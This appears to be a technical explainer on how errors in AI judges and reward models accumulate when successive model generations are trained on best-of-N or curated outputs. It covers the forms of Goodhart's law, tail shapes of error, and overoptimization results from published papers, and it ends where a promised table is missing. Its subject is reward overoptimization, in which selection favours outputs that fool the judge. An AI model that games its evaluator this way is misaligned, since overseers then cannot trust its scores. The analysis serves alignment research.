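# How errors in AI judges add up when each model generation is trained on what the last judge preferred

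## The training loop, the judge's score and the kinds of error in it

Developers of language models often use another AI system, called the judge, to grade what a model writes. The judge may be a reward model (a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer) or an ordinary language model with a grading rubric in its prompt. Judges are faster and cheaper than people, so their scores often decide which outputs the next model learns from. The judge then scores the next model's outputs, and the cycle repeats.

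Every judge sometimes disagrees with people. It scores some outputs higher than they deserve, and selection tends to keep those outputs, so the errors do not cancel out as ordinary measurement errors do. Whether they accumulate over many cycles depends on the kind of error.

### One round, and then the next

Suppose a model, called the base model, writes four answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The judge scores them 5, 6, 7 and 9 out of ten, and the developer keeps the answer that scored 9. The same happens for several thousand other questions. The first round ends when the developer trains a second model on the kept answers, which makes it more likely to write answers like them. In the second round, the second model writes four answers to each question, the judge scores them, and the developer trains a third model on the highest-scoring answers.

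Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran a loop of this kind on Meta's Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each from 0 to 5. The researchers then trained the next model on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, using direct preference optimization, which makes the higher-scoring answer more likely and the other less likely. Unlike in the simple case, the next model also learns from the lowest-scoring answers, and the judge changes from round to round because it is the model itself.

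Such a loop can also arise without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, the user enlarges one, and the dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from this case and describes the loop in three steps: generate, pick, retrain. A better-liked picture is more likely to be picked, but not certain to be. Retraining may also mix in reference data, which nobody selected in this way, such as real photographs or outputs of the base model.

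### True value, score and error

V is the true value of an output, or how good it is by the standard people intend. U is the judge's score and X is the judge's error, so U = V + X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same notation. If the answer scored 9 is really worth 6, its error is +3, and if the answer scored 7 is really worth 7, the judge has picked the worse of the two.

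A judge that adds two points to every answer's correct score picks the same answers as a perfect judge. The damage comes from error that differs between answers to the same question. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) states that the outcome of picking the top-scoring answer depends only on the ranks of the scores.

Best-of-N selection means picking the highest-scoring of N outputs; the sky example is best-of-4. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this method can only return something the model could already write. A rare output that fools the judge therefore has to be among the N outputs to be selected.

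KL divergence measures how far selection or training has moved a model. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, it is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs x, measured in nats. A model that used to answer "yes" half the time and now always does has moved log 2, or about 0.69 nats. For best-of-N selection, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 nats for N = 4. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives this formula as an upper bound on the divergence. KL divergence does not measure quality. Gao and colleagues also warn against using it to compare training methods, because reinforcement learning moved their models much further than best-of-N did for a similar gain.

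The true value is hard to track because collecting enough human ratings is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold judge, a stronger scorer that stands in for people. Their gold judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and they trained smaller judges, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. They then selected outputs with a small judge and scored them with the gold judge. As the small judge's score kept climbing, the gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. However, the gold judge has errors of its own, and this set-up cannot show any mismatch between its scores and what people want.

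### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Several mechanisms fit that description. Scott Garrabrant separated four of them, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines them and gives simple models.

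Regressional error comes from selecting on any imperfect measure. A high score can come from high true value or from a large upward error, and usually it comes from some of each. The judge need not be any less accurate at the top of the scale: the error can have the same distribution for every output, and selection will still collect the outputs where it happened to be large. When V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, the expected true value of an output with score u is

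E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

With equal variances this is u/2, so an output that scores 2 is worth 1 on average. A higher score still means a better output in expectation, but the expected gain is smaller than the difference in scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form the most fundamental of the four and say that it affects every inexact measure.

Extremal error occurs because selection moves outputs into a range where the score relates to true value differently than before. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. In the first, the judge has learned an approximation that works for the outputs it was trained on but fails beyond them. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better, which keeps scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. In the second, the relationship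 itself changes past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

A large enough sample of ordinary outputs shows how big regressional error is, because this error behaves the same way everywhere. The same sample can miss extremal error completely.

Causal error arises when someone raises the score by changing something that does not affect the true value, for instance by lengthening answers when length was correlated with informativeness but did not cause it. Adversarial error arises when an agent with other goals manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this.

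Heavy-tailed error may look like a candidate for a fifth form. It belongs to a different question, however, namely how large the errors get. Kwa and colleagues define a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), grows without limit for every positive t. In plain terms, very large values become rarer more slowly than exponentially. Normal errors are light-tailed, Laplace errors have exponential tails, and Student-t errors have heavy ones. (The definition used by Kwa and colleagues leaves exponential tails on the light side; Gui and colleagues treat them as a class of their own.) With mean 0 and variance 1 in every case, the chance that an error exceeds 6 is:

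| Distribution of the error | Chance of an error above 6 |
|---|---|
| Normal | about 1 in a billion |
| Laplace | about 1 in 9,700 |
| Student-t, three degrees of freedom | about 1 in 1,050 |

Gui and colleagues model all three classes as a true value plus an independent error, and selection gives different results for each class. Heavy-tailed error can therefore be plain regressional error, and extremal error can be light-tailed, which makes it harder to diagnose the kind of error. Under the normal model above, the true value can only rise with the score, so when Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, they concluded that either the noise had another shape or another form of Goodhart's law was involved. They thought extremal error was mainly responsible, but the fall alone could not establish that.

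### Persistent and redrawn error

Errors also differ in whether they recur when the judge scores the same answer again. Persistent error does, as when a judge that always overrates long answers overrates the same long answer at every reading. Redrawn error is noise that changes with each reading, as when a judge gives an answer 9 once and 6 the next time. The next model can learn to write longer answers because the judge consistently favors them, but it can learn little from redrawn error, even though that noise still decides some of the judge's picks.

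Researchers have not settled how common the long-answer bias is in current judges, or which direction it takes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) padded correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to 477 and compared them with wrong answers of ordinary length. Length changed the verdicts of all five reward models tested. An older model favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones scored them lower. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five prompted judges preferred expanded answers and that Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the bias towards harmless padding was 0.547 for a small judge and about 0.13 for stronger ones.

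By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of 21 judges, using ordinary pairs of answers under a single rubric. The padding tests isolate length better because they hold the content roughly fixed. A length bias in either direction affects the training loop. A judge that marks long answers down overrates short ones by comparison, and selection then favours short answers.

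A judge can have a lot of persistent error and very little redrawn error. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. The judges repeated their own scores exactly for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340. One judge also scored 23 points too high on average, on a 100-point scale. That offset alone would not change which answers the judge picks, but the weak correlation would. The study is small and its answers came from a very weak model, so it provides little evidence about frontier judges. It does show that asking a judge the same question twice doesn't test whether the judge is right.

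Norman and colleagues found the same pattern in two judges already in production use. Both agreed with themselves almost perfectly but still favoured one position on the page, departing from an even split by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points. This bias comes from the order of presentation, so a developer who shuffles the order at every reading turns it into error that is redrawn each time.

Other judges often give different verdicts when they assess the same output again. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), one judge scored eight outputs for each of 39 tables, three times each. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the outputs, but the set of top-scoring outputs stayed the same for only 41% of the tables. Modest noise in the scores can change most of the picks when the candidates have similar scores. In *Rating Roulette* (2025),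 the most reliable judge on one benchmark, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs in 61.3% of cases. Part of this variation depends on the sampling temperature. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time with random sampling switched off, and as little as 70% of the time at a common sampling temperature.

Averaging repeated scores reduces only the error that is redrawn each time the judge scores an answer. Yuan and colleagues scored every answer three times and took the average because the scores varied. If half the variance of X is redrawn each time, averaging three scores cuts the total variance from 1 to about 0.67, and no number of scores brings it below 0.5. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) find a similar limit in *CyclicJudge*, where they split benchmark scores into random noise and a fixed offset for each judge.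 More data shrinks the noise but not the offset.

### What "bounded" can mean, and a running example

A claim that a judge's error stays bounded over many rounds may answer any of three questions:

1. Does the true value keep rising, level off or fall?
2. Does it end above, at or below the base model?
3. Does the gap between the judge's score and the true value keep growing?

A judge can look good by one measure and bad by another. If its errors are normally distributed and true value has no ceiling, true value rises without limit, but so does the gap between score and true value, because a fixed share of every gain in score is error. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a run that stopped a little past the peak in true value would already be declining but would still be better than the base model. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" only for the case where the score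 grows without limit and the true value ends no higher than it began.

Levelling off isn't necessarily a problem either. When answers are either right or wrong, the true value has a maximum, and it may have stopped rising because every answer is right. Someone deciding when to stop a loop mostly needs to know whether the true value will fall, but anyone who reports progress by the judge's score needs to know about the gap between that score and the true value.

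In one example, the developer uses best-of-4 selection for ten rounds. Among the base model's outputs, the true value V and the error X are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Error then makes up half the variance of the score, and the score correlates with true value at about 0.71, far higher than for either of Tiwari's two judges. X can be normal, Laplace or Student-t, because its mean and variance don't determine the shape of its tail.

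If the judge stays the same and each new model reproduces the selected outputs exactly, two rounds of picking the best of four outputs are equivalent to one round of picking the best of sixteen. Ten rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 4^10 = 1,048,576 outputs from the base model. This number is the cumulative N, and it corresponds to about 12.9 nats. The largest best-of-N experiment by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 outputs, or about 10 nats.

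An output that the base model writes once in 100,000 tries has a 0.004% chance of appearing in four draws. It is almost certain to appear in a million draws, and it can win if the judge badly overrates it. A test on a few thousand ordinary outputs would probably not have included it.

The assumption that V and X are independent is a simplification. Kwa and colleagues rely on it for their guarantees about light-tailed error, but they say that real reward models seem to violate it. For example, longer answers are sometimes better, so an error that correlates with length will also correlate with true value.

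## What one round of selection does under each kind of error

We continue to assume for now that V and X are independent, because several exact results depend on it. The simplest case is the running example with normal error and one round of best-of-4.

Many of the results below describe what happens as N, the number of draws, grows without limit. No developer draws that many outputs in one round, but several rounds act like a single round with a much larger N, so the limits show what a loop tends toward as it repeats.

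### Normal error takes a fixed share of the gain

Under normal error, an output with score u has an average value of ku, where k is the share Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) from the previous section. Because the error is independent of V, Cov(V, U) equals Var(V), so k equals Cov(V, U) / Var(U). This makes V − kU uncorrelated with U. Since the two are jointly normal, they are also independent, so selecting by score leaves the average of V − kU at zero.

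In the running example, k is one half. The highest of four draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03, and the score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning score averages 1.46, of which 0.73 is true value and 0.73 is error. Selection by a perfect judge would gain 1.03 in true value, so this judge achieves 71% of the possible gain, which equals the correlation between its scores and the true value. If the variance of the error were 4 instead of 1, the winning score would average 2.30, but only 0.46 of that would be true value.

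Drawing more outputs helps slowly. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average true value of 1.77, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 has 2.29. The error in the winning score grows by the same amounts. Going from 4 outputs to 1,000 roughly triples the gain in true value. Under this model, the average true value never falls as the developer draws more outputs.

### What the judge's ranking determines

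Other errors need a more general formula. Rank all the outputs that a model might write for a prompt by the judge's score, and give each a quantile u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Let Q(u) be the average true value of the outputs at quantile u. The winner of N draws sits at quantile u with density N·u^(N−1), so its average true value is

V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

Gui and colleagues treat this identity as standard and build their analysis on it. The curve Q describes the judge and the model together, and N changes only the weights. Half of the weight lies above the 84th percentile of scores with 4 draws, and above the 99th with 64.

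Suppose a judge ranks outputs sensibly, except that the top 1% of its ranking are all worthless. The highest-ranked of 4 randomly drawn outputs comes from that top 1% only 3.9% of the time, so the defect does little harm. The chance rises to 47% with 64 draws and over 99% with 512, even though the judge's average accuracy is the same in each case.

Gui and colleagues also prove that V_N, plotted against N, cannot have more turning points than Q has. If Q rises throughout, extra draws never do harm. If Q rises and then falls, V_N has at most one peak, and once an extra draw stops helping, no later draw will help. Whether selection can do harm therefore depends on the top end of Q, where the judge's largest errors are.

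### Three tails and three end points

Suppose now that the true value has a maximum and the error is still independent of it. A very high score can come from a good output, a large upward error, or both. An output worth 1 needs one unit less error than an output worth 0 to reach that score. The effect of selection depends on how much more likely this makes the better output to score that high.

The effect of one round of selection depends on how steeply the probability density of the error falls at large errors. We measure this steepness by λ, the rate at which the logarithm of the density falls per unit of error, far out in the tail. For normal error, λ grows without limit as the error gets larger. For Laplace error with scale b, it is constant at 1/b. For Student-t error, it shrinks towards zero, so an enormous error is nearly as likely as a slightly smaller one.

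Gui and colleagues prove that the winner's true value has a different limit under each of these three kinds of error. With normal error, it approaches the maximum. With Laplace error, it levels off above the starting mean but below the maximum. With heavy-tailed error, such as Student-t or Pareto, it returns to the starting mean, so selection yields no improvement in the limit.

The plateau is easy to calculate when an output is either right (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0). Once the score is above 1, the log-odds that an output is right equal the log-odds before selection plus λ. If a model is right half the time and the error is Laplace with scale 0.5, the starting log-odds are 0 and λ is 2. The log-odds for scores above 1 are then 2, so the share of right answers levels off at 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88%, however many outputs are drawn. If the model is right only 20% of the time before selection,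 the plateau is 65%.

The next table shows the chance that an output is right, given its score, for this judge and two others. All three have an error variance of 0.5 and therefore the same correlation with the true value, about 0.58.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 88% | 90% |
| 3 | 99% | 88% | 82% |
| 5 | above 99.9% | 88% | 70% |
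| 10 | above 99.9% | 88% | 60% |

Under Student-t error, a score of 10 is weaker evidence of a right answer than a score of 2. Scores above 5 are also far more common, at about one output in 1,200, compared with one in 10,500 under Laplace error and one in 260 million under normal error.

Selection also approaches the three limits at different speeds as N grows. Under Laplace error, the remaining distance to the plateau shrinks exponentially with N, so extra draws soon add little. Under normal error with right-or-wrong answers, the share of wrong winners falls more slowly than any power of N. Under Student-t error, the gain over the starting mean eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, so the winner's true value returns to the starting mean faster when the tails are heavier.

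Under Student-t error, the true value rises and then falls as the number of draws, N, grows, and it can peak at a small N. For right-or-wrong answers and a base rate of 50%, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. Making the errors three times as large mainly lowers the peak and hardly changes the best N. With three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, their formula gives about 58% right answers for 1,000 draws and 52% for 100,000.

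Gui and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with up to 512 draws and a true value spread evenly over a fixed range. The true value kept rising under normal error, and they found no confirmed decline under Laplace error. Student-t error with six or fewer degrees of freedom produced a decline at every correlation they tried. A more accurate judge only delayed the decline. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the true value peaked at 12 draws when the correlation was 0.5 and at 32 draws when it was 0.95. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true value was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall.

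#### The running example under all three tails

The long-run harm from heavy-tailed errors barely appears after one round of best-of-4. In the running example, where true value is normally distributed, the gain is 0.73 under normal error, about 0.75 under Laplace error and about 0.80 under Student-t error with three degrees of freedom. The Student-t judge does best because, for a given variance, heavy-tailed errors are mostly small, and four draws rarely include one of the few huge ones. A developer who compared the three judges after one round would choose the Student-t judge, even though it eventually loses all of its gains.

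The true value has no maximum in this example, so the result of Gui and colleagues does not apply directly, but the same calculation works. Under normal error, the average true value rises without limit as the number of draws grows. Under Laplace error with variance 1, λ is 1.41, and the average true value levels off at λ · Var(V), which is also 1.41. Under normal error, it passes that level in fewer than 30 draws. Under Student-t error, it falls back to 0.

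This happens even when the judge's errors are only rarely heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues show that if the error is normal in 99.9% of cases and heavy-tailed in the other 0.1%, the true value still eventually returns to its starting mean. Making the heavy-tailed cases rarer only delays the return. With four draws, these cases can change the average result by at most 0.4% of the range of true values.

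### Keeping everything above a threshold

A developer may also keep every output that scores above a threshold t, rather than the best of N. Kwa and colleagues studied how the average true value of the kept outputs changes as t rises. Their paper is mainly about KL penalties, but they included this analysis to show that the trouble with heavy tails does not come from the penalty alone. The original proofs are in a 2023 forum post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*.

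Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It requires three things in addition to independence:

- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential. This is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and it means that when two independent errors add up to a very large total, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
- The chance of a very high true value falls faster than the chance of an equally large error, by more than a factor proportional to t.

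Under these conditions, the average true value of the kept outputs returns to the average of all outputs. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and most true values lie between −1 and 1. A good output (true value 1) needs an error of at least 999 to pass, and a bad one (true value −1) needs at least 1,001. Under Student-t error with three degrees of freedom, the good output is only about 0.6% more likely to pass than the bad one.

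The proof also has to rule out every other way of scoring above 1,000. Under the third condition, a true value near 1,000 is much rarer than a huge error. When error is subexponential, a true value and an error both around 500 are also less likely than a single huge error. A very bad output would need an even larger error to score above 1,000, so it is rarer still.

Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error. It requires that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, goes to zero as t rises. If the true value also has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average true value of the kept outputs rises without limit.

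An output worth less than 10 needs an error above t − 10 to pass the threshold t, while an output worth 11 or more passes with any error above t − 11. As t rises, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare compared with the smaller one. With standard normal error, for example, an error above 6 is already about 290 times rarer than an error above 5. Outputs worth less than 10 therefore disappear from the selection, and the same argument works for any other target.

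Laplace error does not meet the condition of Theorem 6, because each additional unit of error lowers the probability density by the same factor, however large the error already is. The plateau at 1.41 in the running example shows that the theorem's conclusion does not hold for Laplace error.

When the judge's error is independent of an output's true value, selection also can't make outputs worse on average than the base model's. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof. If the error is held at any fixed value, the score rises and falls only with the true value, so selecting high scores can only favour better outputs. This is true for every size of error, so it is also true on average. The same reasoning applies to best-of-N selection. Under independence, "catastrophic Goodhart" therefore means that the developer has wasted some computing power and ended up with outputs no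 better than the base model's.

If a judge's error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, selection cannot make the true value fall. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real judges' errors are independent. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues had seen the true value fall. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and true value explains the discrepancy, but they allow that a better search might have found heavier tails, or that the reward models in the two studies may have had different tails.

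### When the size of the error depends on the output

Independence requires the judge to be equally noisy on good and bad outputs. This could fail on a mathematics problem, where right answers tend to resemble each other but wrong ones range from obvious nonsense to polished arguments with one false step. A judge may score the polished wrong answers very highly.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose a judge's scores for right answers are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for wrong answers are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. This judge prefers the right answer in 72% of right-wrong pairs.

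The highest of N normal draws lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. The best right answer therefore scores about 1 + √(2 log N) and the best wrong answer about 1.4 · √(2 log N). For small N the right answer is ahead because of its higher mean, but the score of the best wrong answer grows faster. The two are level when √(2 log N) equals the gap between the means divided by the gap between the standard deviations, which gives

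N* = exp( (gap in means)² / (2 · (gap in standard deviations)²) ).

With gaps of 1 and 0.4, N* is exp(3.125), or about 23. As N grows beyond that, the share of the judge's picks that are right falls toward zero. If the model is right half the time, 70% of the outputs that score 2 are right, but only 5% of those that score 6.

Yano and colleagues call N* a rough scale for the crossover, not the exact best number of draws. It is also very sensitive to its inputs. If the gap between the standard deviations is 0.5 instead of 0.4, N* drops to about 7, and if the gap is 0.3, N* rises to about 260. A developer estimating the standard deviations from a few hundred outputs could easily get the gap wrong by 0.1.

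Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a judge's quality, only determines whether selection helps at first. Selecting from two draws instead of one helps if the judge prefers the right answer in more than half of right-wrong pairs. With many draws, the result depends on how widely the scores of right and wrong answers are spread. If right answers have the lower mean score but the wider spread, selection does harm with few draws, but with enough draws nearly all winners are right. Real judges seem to tend towards the opposite pattern. When Yano and colleagues examined the scores of six reward models, right answers had the higher mean, but wrong answers often had the larger variance.

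Gui and colleagues prove a version for true values on a continuous scale. The error is still normal and averages zero for every output, but its spread depends on the true value. As N grows, the winner's true value approaches the level where the error has the widest spread. If the judge is noisiest on the worst outputs, selection therefore picks the worst outputs, which are well below a random pick. This happens because the logarithm of the probability of a high score s contains a term in s² that depends only on the spread, while the true value enters through a term in s. For large s the squared term dominates, so a wider spread makes a high score more likely than a higher true value does.

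In Gui and colleagues' simulation, the judge's errors had about seven times the spread on the worst outputs as on the best. At a correlation of 0.7, close to that of the running example, the true value peaked at 12 draws. At a correlation of 0.5, it peaked at 4 draws and had fallen below that of random choice by 512. One of the failing judges still had a pairwise accuracy of 83%. At correlations of 0.9 and above, the true value did not decline within 512 draws, though in theory it must eventually. When they reversed the pattern and made the judge noisiest on the best outputs, the true value was highest at 512 draws in every case.

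A judge can do worse because it is more accurate on very good outputs. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and the judge's error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The judge is unbiased at every true value and its errors are light-tailed. Yet nearly all very high scores go to mediocre outputs, because an error of 8 on a mediocre output is much more likely than a true value of 8. If the judge were equally noisy everywhere, the true value of the selected outputs would rise without limit as selection became stricter.

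Kwa and colleagues state that the true value goes to 0 in this example, but the limit appears to be 1. Within the noisy range, a better output still needs a smaller error to reach the same score, so the selected outputs slowly concentrate at the upper edge of the range. At a score of 8, the average true value is about 0.5. Their conclusion still holds, since a limit of 1 is very far from the unlimited growth under independence.

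*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a worse case, in which a judge that is again unbiased, meaning right on average for every kind of output, can still select the worst ones. The error on a bad output is equally likely to be large and positive or large and negative, and its size grows rapidly as outputs get worse. Selection discards the half of the terrible outputs that receive terrible scores, but the other half receive the highest scores of all. This works whenever true value has a finite mean and no lower limit.

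### Strong, weak and benign Goodhart

Some kinds of dependence don't do this damage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and distinguishes four outcomes as selection becomes extreme. With no Goodhart effect, the true value approaches its maximum and the score remains informative. In the benign case, the true value also approaches its maximum, but the correlation between score and true value shrinks to zero among the outputs that pass the threshold. In the weak case, the average true value stays below some level short of its maximum. In the strong case, the average true value approaches its minimum.

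Normal error is the benign case. In the running example, about one output in 430 scores above 4. These outputs have an average true value of 2.2, so they are very good as a group. Within the group, however, the correlation between score and true value is only 0.27, compared with 0.71 among all outputs, so the judge can hardly tell which of them is best.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that this stays benign when V and X are jointly normal and correlated with each other. The share of the score that is true value becomes

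k = (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 · Cov(V, X)),

which is the earlier formula when the covariance is zero. They assume that the true value varies more than the error, and this assumption guarantees a positive k. Without it, k can be negative. With variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, k is −0.25, and selection makes outputs worse from the first draw. But such a judge has a negative correlation with the true value among ordinary outputs too, so a modest sample of human ratings would expose it.

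The effect of a positive covariance between true value and error depends on what the developer holds fixed. Majka and El-Mhamdi fix the score threshold and find that a positive covariance lowers the true value of the selected outputs, because error makes up more of any given score. With a fixed number of draws, it usually raises their true value. Suppose the true value V has variance 1 and the error X has variance 0.5. Raising the covariance from 0 to 0.3 lowers k from 0.67 to 0.62, but it also spreads the scores out. As a result, the gain in true value from best-of-4 rises from 0.84 to 0.92. A judge that exaggerates the merits of good outputs does little harm in best-of-N selection, which uses only the ranking.

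Heavy-tailed error is more sensitive to dependence. Under independence, it brings the true value back to the starting mean, which Majka and El-Mhamdi class as weak. They also give an example with dependence, in which the true value is never negative and averages 1, the error follows a Pareto distribution, and large errors tend to fall on poor outputs. The true value then goes to zero, its minimum, so the outcome is strong. At very high thresholds, a lighter tail also makes the true value lower in this example, whereas under independence it would have made the outcome milder. If the smallest possible error is 1, outputs that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001 with a tail parameter of 3, and about 0.000001 with a parameter of 4, which gives a lighter tail.

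Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default when nobody has characterised the error mathematically, because the better outcomes require narrow conditions. They argue from theory and do not measure any judge, so "default" is stronger than their evidence justifies, although the pattern Yano and colleagues found in real reward models gives it some support. Two judges with the same accuracy on ordinary outputs can end at opposite extremes, so high accuracy on those outputs doesn't rule out strong Goodhart.

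The weak case is too broad for someone running a training loop, because it includes both the Laplace plateau, where the developer keeps a permanent gain, and the full return to the starting mean. The table below therefore compares each limit with the base model. "Unbounded" means the true value has no maximum.

| Type of error | Limit of the true value as N grows | Final position against the base model |
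|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent of V | The maximum; rises without limit if V is unbounded | Above |
| Laplace, independent of V | A plateau: 88% right answers in the example that starts at 50%; 1.41 in the running example | Above |
| Student-t or Pareto, independent of V, with a lighter tail for V | The starting mean, after a peak | Level |
| Jointly normal with V, positive correlation between score and V | Rises without limit | Above |
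| Normal, widest on the best outputs | The maximum | Above |
| Normal, only on mediocre outputs (the example by Kwa and colleagues) | The upper edge of the noisy range | Above, but bounded |
| Normal, widest on the worst outputs | The minimum, often after a peak | Below |
| Pareto, largest on poor outputs (the example by Majka and El-Mhamdi) | The minimum | Below |

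## Adding up the rounds when the judge stays the same

The limits in the table above apply when N is very large. A developer who draws four outputs per prompt is far from them after one round but much closer after ten rounds with the same judge, because the numbers of draws in each round multiply together.

### Why the draws multiply

The judge's scores rank everything the base model might write for a prompt. An output's rank, u, is the share of outputs that score no higher than it does. The best of N outputs from the base model ranks at or below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. If the second model reproduces the distribution of these best outputs exactly, each of its outputs also ranks at or below u with probability u^N. The best of N outputs from the second model therefore ranks at or below u with probability (u^N)^N, or u^(N²). After t rounds the probability is u^(N^t), the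 same as for the best of N^t outputs from the base model.

The previous section described a judge that ranks outputs sensibly, except that the outputs it ranks in the top 1% are worthless. With best-of-4 selection, the share of worthless picks is 3.9% after one round, 15% after two, 47% after three and 92% after four.

The rule requires exact retraining and an unchanged ranking of outputs, though the judge's scores may drift within that ranking. The number of draws may also vary between rounds, so a round of best-of-4 and a round of best-of-8 make best-of-32. Outputs with equal scores keep their proportions from the base model, so the average true value at each rank never changes. Every formula from the previous section therefore still holds, with N^t in place of N.

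*BOND* (2024) states this rule and uses it to train models in small steps. In one test, the researchers trained a summarisation model towards the best of 2 or 4 outputs and moved the starting point to the current model every 1,000 training steps. They compared this with training directly towards the best of 4, 8 or 16 outputs from the original model. The direct runs levelled off, while the repeated ones kept improving. Both reached about the same score ranks for a given KL divergence from the original model, as the rule predicts. The researchers measured only the judge's score, so the test doesn't show what happened to true value.

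The rule also gives the loop's end point. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated best-of-N converges to a model that no other model beats more than half the time when the judge scores their outputs. If the number of possible outputs is finite, that model writes only the outputs the judge scores highest.

### Curation by a softer choice

Ferbach and colleagues model a user's choice among Midjourney's pictures as a matter of chance. The current model produces K candidates, and candidate i is the pick with probability

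e^(U_i) / (e^(U_1) + … + e^(U_K)),

where U is the score that guides the choice. For the four answers about the sky, with scores of 5, 6, 7 and 9, the last has an 83% chance and the one before it 11%. Unlike best-of-N, this model depends on the scale of the scores. If the judge divided all four scores by ten, the best answer's chance would drop to 31%.

Retraining on the picks multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends on its score. Ferbach and colleagues show that this factor is always below K, because an output can at most win every comparison it enters. In best-of-N, the factor likewise never exceeds N, so after t rounds no output can be more than N^t times as likely as under the base model. An answer that the base model writes once in 100,000 tries therefore cannot make up most of the outputs until the eighth round of best-of-4, however much the judge overrates it.

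When K is large, the sum in the formula is close to K times its average, and the factor becomes e^U / E[e^U]. Each round then multiplies an output's probability by e^U, up to a constant, and t rounds multiply it by e^(tU). Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same solution. In RLHF, the developer maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, and the best possible model has probabilities proportional to the base model's times e^(U/β). The two agree when β = 1/t, so ten rounds of curation amount to one RLHF run with a penalty weight of 0.1, and every further round weakens the penalty.

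Their convergence theorem assumes that the score has a ceiling. The average of e^U then rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^U) / e^(U_max),

so the loop keeps gaining as long as the scores differ. In the long run the average reaches its maximum and the variance goes to zero. If the base model gives the top score level some probability, the final model consists of the base model's top-scoring outputs in their original proportions.

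The theorem is useful in practice for rating scales with a ceiling, such as 0 to 10. Suppose the judge gives full marks to 5% of the base model's answers, and 80% of those full-mark answers are right. With best-of-4, 96% of the selected answers have full marks after three rounds. Almost all the answers then tie, so the judge has little left to select on, and the share of right answers settles at 80%. A developer could estimate that figure before the loop starts by checking a sample of the base model's full-mark answers. This check is needed because the theorem only describes the score, and the final true value depends on the true value of the top-scoring outputs.

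The large-K formula is a poor guide to a loop with four candidates. Such a loop can multiply an output's probability by at most 4 in each round, but the formula can give a much larger factor for a very high-scoring output. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies a loop that alternates between two judges, bounds how far the actual factor can be from the large-K one. For bounded scores, the difference is at most a constant times √(log K / K), so it disappears as K grows.

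### The running example over ten rounds

The table uses the running example, with persistent error. Its values come from the formula that Gui and colleagues use for one round, with N replaced by 4^t. They are new calculations, not published results.

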